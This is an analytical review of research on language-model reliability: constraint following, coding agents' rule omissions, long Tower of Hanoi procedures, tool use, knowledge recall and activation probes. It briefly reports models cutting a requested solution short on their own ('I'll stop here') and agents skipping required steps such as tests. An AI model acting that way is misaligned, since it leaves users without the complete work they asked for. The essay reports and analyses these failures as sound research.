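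Xu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from reasoning. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on their tasks from 22.3 to 37.6 percent and Qwen3.5-9B's from 16.0 to 28.0 percent, while the average response grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Their constraints often demand a keyword at an exact position or a length within a narrow range, and a draft helps with both. Their models are also newer. So whether reasoning improves control depends on the constraint, and the average benefit across many types of constraint can easily be near zero.

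### Constraints that spoil a correct answer

Constraints can also make a model fail the task itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had already solved, described features of its correct answer as constraints, and asked again. If the correct solution had used two equations and 90 words, the new prompt might ask for two equations and 90 words. The model had therefore already shown that it could solve the problem while meeting the constraints.

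With five such constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4 percent of the problems it had solved without them, averaged over mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts. The figure for GPT-4.1 mini was 94.3 percent in mathematics but only 50.8 percent in programming. The scoring covered only the task, so an answer could violate every constraint and still pass.

A missing ability can hardly explain these losses, but something other than the constraints might, since any change to a prompt can change whether a borderline answer is correct. Qi and colleagues therefore reworded the mathematics problems to the same length as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Six models still solved 93 to 98 percent of the problems they had originally solved when these were reworded, and 87 to 91 percent when constraints were added. Qi and colleagues call the loss from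 rewording negligible, but for Qwen2.5-14B it was 6.8 of the 9.7 points lost in total. Beyond the effect of rewording, the constraints lowered the six models' results by about 3 to 8 points. Qi and colleagues made no such comparison for programming, where the losses were largest.

Some of the failures were also artefacts of automatic scoring. Models that reason at length often found the right solution but left out a unit or wrote the answer in an unexpected form, so the scorer rejected it. Models that answer directly made real reasoning errors more often.

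In the failed attempts, the models attended more to the constraints, especially towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that this extra attention disrupts the reasoning. It could equally be a symptom, since difficulty fitting an answer to a word limit may cause a model to attend to the limit more. Telling the model to put the correct solution first did not reliably help.

### Omissions and defaults in coding agents

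Coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, work under dozens of standing rules. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 programming jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across places such as the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions. The models followed 72 to 86 percent of the rules that the jobs tested.

Of 8,440 failures, 77 percent were omissions, in which the agent did not do something a rule required or fell short of a minimum. Another 21 percent were oversteps, such as doing something forbidden. Omissions were more common mainly because agents had more than three times as many chances to make them. Agents failed 23.8 percent of the rules that required something and 20.8 percent of those that forbade something or set a maximum. The distinction still matters for control because a filter that blocks forbidden commands cannot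 make an agent run the tests it has skipped. A developer would also need a checklist of required steps to complete before the job counts as finished.

An agent may also comply with a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. To check for this, Huang and colleagues reran tasks with the rule removed and supplemented the results with hand-assigned labels. All 12 models scored lower on rules that go against default behaviour than they did overall, by an average of 5.8 points. Because those rules make up just over half of the total, the average gap between them and the other rules is about 12 points.

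Language models took part in 87 percent of the verdicts. When another model replaced the judge, the two judges agreed on only 62 percent of a sample of 116, so the overall percentages are not very reliable. The finding about defaults is more reliable because it held for every model tested when Huang and colleagues used only the verdicts that programs reached without a language model.

A simpler experiment isolates models' tendency to give the default answer. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. They counted how often each model still gave the ordinary correct answer, using only items it had solved under ordinary instructions. On one set of reading questions, the model with 0.8 billion parameters did so 96 percent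 of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model with 27 billion. Guessing at random among the four options would have given the correct one only 25 percent of the time, so confusion cannot explain the smaller model's result.

The models had to choose an option with their first token, so they could not work out the correct answer before avoiding it. The failure rate fell steeply with model size on every dataset except MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. There, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97 percent of the problems but omitted the required doubling of the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

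## Carrying out long procedures, with and without tools

A model that can apply a rule once may still fail when a task requires applying it hundreds of times in a row. Researchers often test this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

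The procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi is short. To move n disks to the third peg, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. But each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

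### Small errors over many steps

As with counting, a model that gets each of N independent steps right with probability q gets them all right with probability q^N, so even a small error rate makes a long procedure likely to fail.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 31 steps | Over 255 steps | Over 1,023 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 7.7% | 0.003% | 69 |
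| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. Success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(q) steps, and the last column of the table uses s = ½. A rise in q from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies by ten the length of task that a model can finish half the time, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

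The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects an error. Neither assumption is exactly true. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a model can undo a legal but useless move, although an illegal move invalidates the solution.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by a team at Apple in June 2025, started a public argument about what such failures mean. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, and solutions longer than necessary still counted as correct. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and, with a few more, solved none of the puzzles. Sampling more solutions did not help with the largest puzzles. As the puzzles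 approached the size at which the models failed completely, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Even when the prompt spelled out the algorithm and a model only had to carry it out, the model failed at about the same number of disks. The result was similar for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

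Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had mostly measured how much text the models could or would write. Writing down a move takes about ten tokens, so a long enough solution exceeds the models' 64,000-token limit. Some models stopped on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

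Output length can explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not where the collapse began. At ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and a full list of moves exceeds the limit only at 13 disks or more. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came earlier and suggests that models cut their answers short even when the full list would fit. That would explain missing final moves, but not errors early in the list. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

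They also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. If every attempt had that chance of success, a program that checked ten attempts against the rules would find a correct solution about 87 percent of the time. So at least at eight disks, this model's failure looks more like a control deficit than a capability limit.

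A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If it did so in 95 percent of attempts, its error rate would be about 1 in 600 moves, and at that rate it should have solved eight disks about two times in three. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions in its reasoning were right, so it must have made more errors per move as the number of disks grew.

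Lawsen's programs show that models can state the procedure, but not that they can carry it out. The models in the Apple experiment had failed even when the prompt gave them the procedure. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may simply remember one.

Lawsen was right about another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution, so the zeros the models received on these cases were clearly a measurement artefact. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases, but they point out that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

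Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the puzzle experiment with only solvable cases and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases for the model were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty for a model.

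### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles when asked for only a few moves at a time, which suggests that the length of the answer is not the main obstacle. Each prompt contained the current position and asked for the next few moves, and the following prompt continued from the resulting position. Over ten trials at each size, the model failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns, with a shared memory of the moves so far, did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

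Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a Tower of Hanoi tool that moves one disk, blocks illegal moves and returns the new position. Both models' performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They tended to go round in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position made the same move as before about 40 percent of the time. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which performance collapses is uncertain.

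An interface like this makes one part of the task easier and another harder. A model that writes the whole list of moves can recite a familiar sequence from the beginning, but a model shown a position in the middle of the puzzle has to work out the next move. After a wrong move, it may be in a position that no textbook solution passes through. Its prompt also contains all its earlier moves, including the useless ones. This may matter a good deal, because the model got stuck in loops only in the two set-ups that showed it a record of its earlier moves.

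### Execution when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues directly tested the effect of a model's own mistakes, using a task that requires no planning and no knowledge from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

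Without written reasoning, five of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right nearly every time, all except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, an average error rate of at least 4.5 percent per turn. Larger models lasted longer. Since most of the smaller ones could already do a single step and the task required no extra knowledge, size mainly made an existing ability more reliable on this task.

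#### A model's own errors

The error rate also rose as a run went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the text, the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it, or both. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. They scored whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so a wrong total in the history did not count as a new error.

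After a history with no mistakes, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text. After a series of sums with mistakes in them, another mistake is likely.

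Increasing model size solved the problem of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate.

Written reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting earlier turns from the prompt also helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Neither switching on reasoning nor deleting old turns changes the weights, so the additional errors from self-conditioning are a control deficit. However, deleting the history can't correct a total that is already wrong.

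#### How far newer models get

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply while staying at least 80 percent accurate. Without written reasoning, no model they tested managed more than six, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This is expected given the limits on computation in a single pass, although such a sum does not strictly require sequential steps.

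With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. Its 2,176 words are far beyond the 255 moves at which the models tested by the Apple team failed, but the tasks are not equivalent, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position after the previous move.

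Real jobs also seldom come with a complete plan. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in which GPT-5 variants and Claude models attempted progressively longer versions of the same kinds of task, involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the number of steps grew, poor planning and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. A language model assigned these causes, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs. Experiments that supply a plan therefore isolate one source of failure, which may not be the largest on long practical jobs.

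### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single reply containing them would have run to about ten million tokens, so the team split the job into separate calls to the model, with one move in each:

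1. A program wrote a new prompt containing a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replied with the next move and the position it would lead to.
3. The program discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again.
4. It collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
5. It put the winning position and move into the next prompt.

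The strategy works for any even number of disks. A standard rule of this kind alternates between two kinds of move. The first moves the smallest disk one peg to the right, or back to the first peg if it is on the third. The second is the only legal move of another disk. With such a rule, the model needs only the previous move to determine which kind comes next.

#### Why a lead of three votes is enough

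Suppose the model chooses the right move with probability q and otherwise always makes the same wrong one. If the program waits until one answer is k votes ahead, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. With a per-move accuracy of q = 0.999 and a single reply per move, the chance of completing a million moves without an error is effectively zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

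Dividing the job into small pieces matters as much as voting. At the same error rate, if each call had to produce 5,000 moves, fewer than 1 percent of the replies would be entirely correct, and the votes would be scattered over many different wrong lists. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps their models could carry out.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 positions, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same position wrong both times. In the full run, however, some positions produced repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly with these positions. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that if they had repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two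 votes would both have been wrong at more positions.

#### What the run shows about the model

The model's error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, whereas in the Apple experiment it must have grown considerably. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that choosing a move from a given position does not become much harder with more disks. The extra errors in the Apple experiment more likely came from having to keep track of the position through a long text.

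| Experiment | What the model had to produce | Help during the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | The whole list of moves | None, or the algorithm in the prompt | Collapse from seven or eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | The next few moves | Current position | Consistent failure from about eight disks |
| Su and colleagues | One move | Current position, all earlier moves, illegal moves blocked | Collapse at fewer disks than with the whole list |
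| Meyerson and colleagues | One move and the new position | Strategy, current position, previous move, voting | 20 disks without an error |

Models still failed when given the algorithm in the Apple experiment and when given the position in the two retests. The successful run supplied both and added voting. No experiment varied these three one at a time with the same model, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

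People did much of the work in advance. They chose the strategy, divided the task into single moves, and used positions with known answers to work out how large a lead the voting required. The strategy was probably not beyond the models, since Meyerson and colleagues report that models suggest it most often when they aren't given one. Dividing the task was the larger contribution, and the run doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could have organised the work itself.

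It does show that the model can apply a simple rule to a given position about 999 times in 1,000, and that software can turn this into a million correct moves without consulting the solution. The earlier failures reflect missing inference-time control if the system is allowed to divide the task and vote on each move. A model that has to write everything in one reply still can't solve the 20-disk puzzle, because the solution is too long.

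### A program that the model cannot run

An ordinary program would have solved the same puzzle almost instantly, without any voting. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) examined what a model gains from being able to run such a program. They used a task that is very unlikely to appear in training data.

The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula term by term. Each term has a switch and three of the 12 input bits, and equals 1 if the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The formula's output is the parity of its terms. The prompt lists the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and the model must name the three bits in the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right 0.45 percent of the time.

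The prompt contains everything the model needs to find the new term's three bits. For each example, the model can work out the parity of the known terms and compare it with the output. If they differ, the new term must equal 1. The three bits are the ones that equal 1 in every example where the new term equals 1. Adding known terms lengthens this procedure without introducing a new kind of difficulty.

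Koplow and colleagues gave this task to OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with reasoning set to high effort. Both were leading models, but newer ones have since replaced them.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 without tools | Sol 5.6 running code | Opus 4.8 without tools | Opus 4.8 running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
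| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four further attempts by Sol 5.6 with code ended in server errors, which the table leaves out.

Small errors could accumulate to produce this collapse. About half of the switches are on in any example, so 127 known terms and 32 examples require about 2,000 small evaluations. If a single slip spoiled the answer, an error rate of 1 in 600 would reduce success to about 3 percent with 127 known terms and about 67 percent with 15. Both figures are close to the results for Opus 4.8. The match doesn't prove that the models worked this way, and they may have taken shortcuts or given up on the longer problems.

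Running code might help a model beyond carrying out the computation, because writing a program could lead it to a better method and seeing the output gives it a chance to revise. To test this, Koplow and colleagues used two smaller models, Qwen3 versions with 4 and 30 billion parameters, that had just solved a problem with 31 known terms by running a program. They left the program and its output in the prompt, told each model that it could no longer run code, and gave it new examples for the next term. Each model could answer once and then revise up to three times.

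With a working program in the prompt but no interpreter to run it, both models did no better than guessing. Over 500 trials, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.2 percent on its first answer to zero after revising, and the larger model's stayed at 0.4 percent. With the interpreter, the smaller model had been highly accurate and the larger one close to perfect.

The number of runs also mattered, but only for the weaker model. The 30-billion-parameter model often needed only one run, even with 127 known terms. The 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running its program, reading the result and correcting the code, so it was also using the interpreter to find mistakes in its program.

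### What a tool contributes

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. The comparison fits tests of finding a method better than tests of executing one. A student who makes a copying error on line 40 of a calculation loses marks for accuracy, but the teacher would not usually conclude that the student doesn't understand integration.

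Whether an interpreter repairs control or supplies a missing ability depends on what the same weights can do without it. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, a language model chose every move, which is fairly clear evidence that at least one small model can execute the procedure when software divides up the work. For this puzzle, then, a program is just a much more efficient way to make execution reliable.

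The hidden formulas are a less certain case. Koplow and colleagues showed that the interpreter executed the procedure but supplied no missing facts. They did not test whether the models could have done the calculation in small pieces. A program could prompt a model for the parity of the known terms in one example at a time, take a vote, and assemble the results. If accuracy recovered, the collapse would be a control deficit. If it didn't, the model would be unable to do the interpreter's work even in pieces. Sol 5.6's ten correct answers with 15 known terms make a control deficit more likely, at least for that model.

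In other tasks, the tool also supplies the method. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, Vira and Harris (2026) gave three models 285 geometric problems with and without a Python interpreter and web search. One task was to join a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through the corners of any triangle. Standard software libraries can do this with one command. The models solved 4 to 16 percent of these triangulation problems on their own and 40 to 64 percent with tools. A model can call a library routine without knowing how it works, so most of this gain is ability added by the tools. Even with tools, the scores are surprisingly low for a problem that one correct command solves.

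Across the whole benchmark, tools helped much less. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 57.6 to 66.4 percent, GPT-5.2 from 57.6 to 64.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 34.9 to 38.1 percent. Scores fell on some tasks, but a few of these losses may be due to chance, because each model answered each problem only once and some tasks had ten problems or fewer.

Many of the remaining errors were answers in which each part looked right but the whole broke a condition of the problem. In one case, a model had to use two lines to divide a square into specified kinds of shapes. It reasoned correctly about the number of pieces and drew valid lines, but produced a four-sided piece where the problem required a five-sided one. With tools, the share of such errors among Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 68 to 44 percent, while the share of empty or abandoned answers tripled. For GPT-5.2, the share of such errors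 rose and the share of abandoned answers fell. Another language model sorted the failures into these types, so the shares are approximate.

An interpreter checks the whole answer against every condition only if the model programs that check and states the conditions correctly. Some problems also require something the tools do not include. All three models scored zero, with and without tools, on levelling a landscape by a sequence of explosions, because they could not query the simulator that determined each explosion's effect.

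### Models that leave the tool unused

A tool doesn't help if the model doesn't call it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often this happens in four small open models. They had each model answer each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without help. If it got a problem wrong even once, they counted a calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. Then they offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it.

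| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator | Share of these where it did not use it | Share of the other problems where it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 70% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,623 | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2,085 | 75% | 31% |

Three of the models did not use the calculator on most of the problems where they needed it. A model counted as needing help even if it got a problem right nine times in ten, and answering such a problem directly is not a serious mistake. Even so, a model that used the calculator sensibly would use it much more often on the problems it found hard. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used it on 25 percent of the problems where it needed help and on 31 percent of the problems it always got right.

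All the models could call the tool, so this is not a missing ability to use it. They also had at least some information about the difficulty. Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model needed the calculator, and on arithmetic it did reasonably well for most of the models. They then had software force the token that opens a tool call when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool, and block that token otherwise.

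On new arithmetic problems, this reduced the share of wrong decisions from 42 to 9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 38 to 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On factual questions with a search tool, where the probe was less accurate, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent and from 29 to 16 percent. The weights stayed the same, so a large part of the failure to call tools is a control deficit. But the experiment measured only whether the decision to call a tool was correct, and a model can still enter the wrong sum into the calculator. For arithmetic, a developer could also skip the probe and send every calculation to the calculator, though some of those calls would be unnecessary.

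## Knowledge a model holds but does not use

A model can hold the knowledge it needs and still answer wrongly, just as it can have a calculator and not use it. When a model gets a factual question wrong, it may never have learned the fact in training, or the fact may be in its weights but the model may fail to recall it when asked that question. A better prompt or more reasoning may be enough to bring out a stored fact, but only more training or an outside source can supply a missing one.

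### Stored facts and recalled facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had encoded a fact, meaning stored it in its weights, by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and having it continue the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They checked whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without that text, two direct and two reverse. For example, a direct question about the rock band Oasis is where the band played its first gig, and a reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

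Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two tasks that include the article's text, which are always run without written reasoning. It counts as known only if the model passes all four other questions. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all facts. The last three columns break down the encoded facts.

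| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 and 34 percent of the total.

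This gap looks larger than it is because "encoded" and "known" have different standards. A model that passed each task or question with probability 0.9, independently and regardless of whether it had the article's text, would pass at least one of two tasks 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.1^2) and all four questions 66 percent of the time (0.9^4). These rates are close to the results of the two leading models. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the tasks with the article's text. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, so by this measure it failed to recall about 17 percent, roughly half the share that fails the full test. The article's text may also have helped models to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but they used a language model to identify them.

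Rare facts are good evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited pages.

Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly, but only in models trained to reason. In the same models, it recovered at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. The questions require no chain of inference, so reasoning probably helps a model find the stored fact. These models also gave the right answer more consistently when they reasoned, so reasoning doesn't just produce more varied guesses. But the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to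 reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once in eight tries and less likely to be right nearly every time.

When a model answers without reasoning first, its failure to recall facts that reasoning would recover is a control deficit. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the 11 to 12 percent that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 never recalled matters more for them. Those facts are not clearly beyond the models, which recalled them when given the preceding text from the article, even though it did not contain the answer. But someone who asks about a fact seldom has that text. Some of these failures also reflect unreliable recall, because a fact counts as unknown if the model gets one of the questions right in only half of its tries.

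The larger Gemma 3 models encoded more facts and also recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. Without reasoning, that share rose from 6 percent with 1 billion parameters to 24, 37 and 47 percent with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues nonetheless conclude from these models that greater size increases what a model encodes but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. Failures to recall encoded facts without reasoning did rise from about 13 percent of all facts in the smallest model to 40 percent in the largest, but the smallest model had encoded so few facts that there were few it could fail to recall.

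### Comparing by a shortcut

A model may also recall two facts separately and then ignore them when a question needs both. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for each length. Ranking the two rivers by a model's own estimates gave the right answer considerably more often than asking the model to compare them. The method slightly favours the estimates, because it uses the most confident of three for each length but scores every comparison.

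The models relied partly on the order of the names, on how famous each thing was, and on whether its name tends to appear near words like "longest". To separate these influences, Lehmann and colleagues built comparisons in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. Order mattered most, and Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Fame raised the chance of being correct by roughly 10 to 25 percent when it pointed to the right answer. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula that used only such cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

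Larger models made better use of their knowledge. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers when the numbers were accurate, while models with 7 or 8 billion did not. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparisons.

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all of their answers were more consistent with their own numbers, and the gap between small and large models narrowed. Without written reasoning, a model has to retrieve both numbers and compare them in a single pass, which may be too much for a small model. If written steps are allowed, much of the failure is due to missing control. A short program could go further by prompting the model for each number and doing the comparison itself.

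### How a probe works

Behavioural tests find stored knowledge only if some prompt brings it out. Researchers also look for it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. At each layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, every token has a list of 3,584 such numbers.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred or more labelled texts, such as messages that do or don't describe a medical emergency, and records the activations h at one layer. An ordinary statistical method then finds weights w and a constant b that make the following probability high for the emergencies and low for the other messages:

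P(emergency) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The researcher then tests the probe on new messages. The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the model's activations. However, the probe learned that formula from labelled examples, and the model may have no equivalent.

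### Clinical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. The model detected 65 of these hazards (45.1 percent) in its replies. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues subtracted the detection rate from the AUROC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

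The subtraction is not valid because the two figures are on different scales. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Unlike AUROC, a detection rate depends on the alarm threshold, since a system can detect every hazard by raising an alarm about every message.

The same set of scores can therefore have a high AUROC and a low detection rate. If the scores for hazardous and benign messages formed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 98.2 percent would detect 45 percent of hazards at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 benign messages. At the language model's false-alarm rate of 16 percent, the probe would detect about 97 percent.

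When the model and the probe are both measured by accuracy, the model scores 70 percent (281 of 400 messages) and the probe about 96 percent. This 26-point gap is still large, but the scoring and the choice of messages probably both inflate it.

The scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the detection rate rose to 72.9 percent. About half of the apparent misses, 40 of 79, were therefore scoring errors.

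The probe may also have relied partly on who wrote the messages. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier using only the source would label 320 of the 400 messages correctly, or 80 percent, which is better than the language model did. The probe already had an AUROC of 96 percent at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so most of the information it used was probably in the wording. Testing it on the physician's messages alone would remove the difference in source.

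Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for such cues more carefully. They gave small models pairs of multi-step arithmetic problems that differed only in whether an earlier step contained a mistake. Probes detected the mistake with an AUROC above 98 percent. The probes still scored above 91 percent on kinds of mistake they had not been trained on, so they had not simply learned the marks of particular mistakes. But among the problems with a mistake, the same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether it would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 47 and 53 percent.

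### Correcting errors by steering

If the model's answer depends on what a probe reads, changing the activations should change the answer. In steering, the software adds a multiple α of a chosen direction v to the activations at some layer and lets the model continue:

h′ = h + αv

The direction may be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers.

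Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions and six steering strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers. Roy and colleagues suggest that the signal may accompany errors without causing them, or that changing one layer at one position is too crude.

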